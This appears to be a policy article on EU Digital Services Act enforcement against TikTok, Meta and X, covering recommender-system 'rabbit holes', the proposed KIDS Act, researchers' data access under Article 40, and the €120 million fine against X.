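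The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. A study by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) offers some support for the second demand. They asked 806 Twitter users in 2023 about posts from their own feeds. Compared with a chronological feed, the platform's algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility but also favoured posts from users' own political side.

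That study concerned political posts on another platform, so we can't use it to predict what would happen to a teenager's videos about dieting. People with an eating disorder might also explicitly ask for such videos. Likes and shares can be misleading too. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that some people share a video to draw attention to a problem, not because they want to see more of it. TikTok could test the proposed changes on a random group of users before applying them to everyone.

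The findings are preliminary. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened the proceedings in February 2024, and this was its fifth set of preliminary findings against TikTok. The part of the case on advertising transparency ended with binding commitments in December 2025, but none of the five sets of findings has led to a fine. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the Commission could order interim measures if users faced serious harm while the case was pending.

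The delay suggests that opacity is not the only obstacle to accountability. In this case the Commission had enough evidence to question TikTok and form a view, but after more than two and a half years it still had not penalized the company. The AliExpress fine of July 2026 shows that breaching the same duties can lead to a penalty, although the spread of illegal products is easier to judge than the effect of legal videos on someone's mood.

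The Commission's investigation of Meta is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breached the DSA. It has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but has not published preliminary findings on them. Martin reports that officials are looking beyond TikTok, and that the TikTok investigation inspired part of the Commission's proposed KIDS Act. The act would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Regulators could then enforce a specific rule without having to show in each case that a platform had misjudged a risk.

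### Researchers' access to data under Article 40

The Commission cannot investigate every feed itself. Article 40 of the DSA therefore gives rights of access to others as well. Leerssen, in *Outside the Black Box*, describes three levels:

- Regulators can demand the data they need to check whether a platform complies. They can also require it to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.
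- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can obtain data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data.
- Other researchers, potentially including journalists and campaign groups, can ask the platform directly for data that is already public.

The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025. In principle, a vetted researcher could now request the results of an experiment like TikTok's control group. But the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Leerssen objects to the second condition because it makes researchers serve the regulator's purposes. He argues that research seldom directly proves a violation, and more often gives regulators a reason to investigate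 or leads a platform to change its behaviour before any investigation begins.

Privacy is the hardest problem with wider access. A public post can still concern someone's private life, and the best evidence of a rabbit hole would be a record of everything a person watched. Rieder and Hofmann suggest letting researchers run their analyses on the platform's servers, so that the data stays there. This protects users better than handing over copies, but researchers must trust the platform to run the analysis on complete data.

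Researchers have often struggled to get even public data. In 2020 Facebook threatened legal action against researchers at New York University whose browser plugin collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow which posts were spreading. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data, which often left them with incomplete or unreliable information.

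In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, of €120 million, against X. One of the three breaches was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Its terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, for instance by using software to copy it from X's pages, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

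X also had to submit an action plan for giving researchers access and repairing the archive, and the Commission has since accepted the plan. Its success will depend on details that researchers can record themselves, such as how many applications X approves, how long it takes to reply, and whether the data it supplies matches what volunteers see in their feeds.
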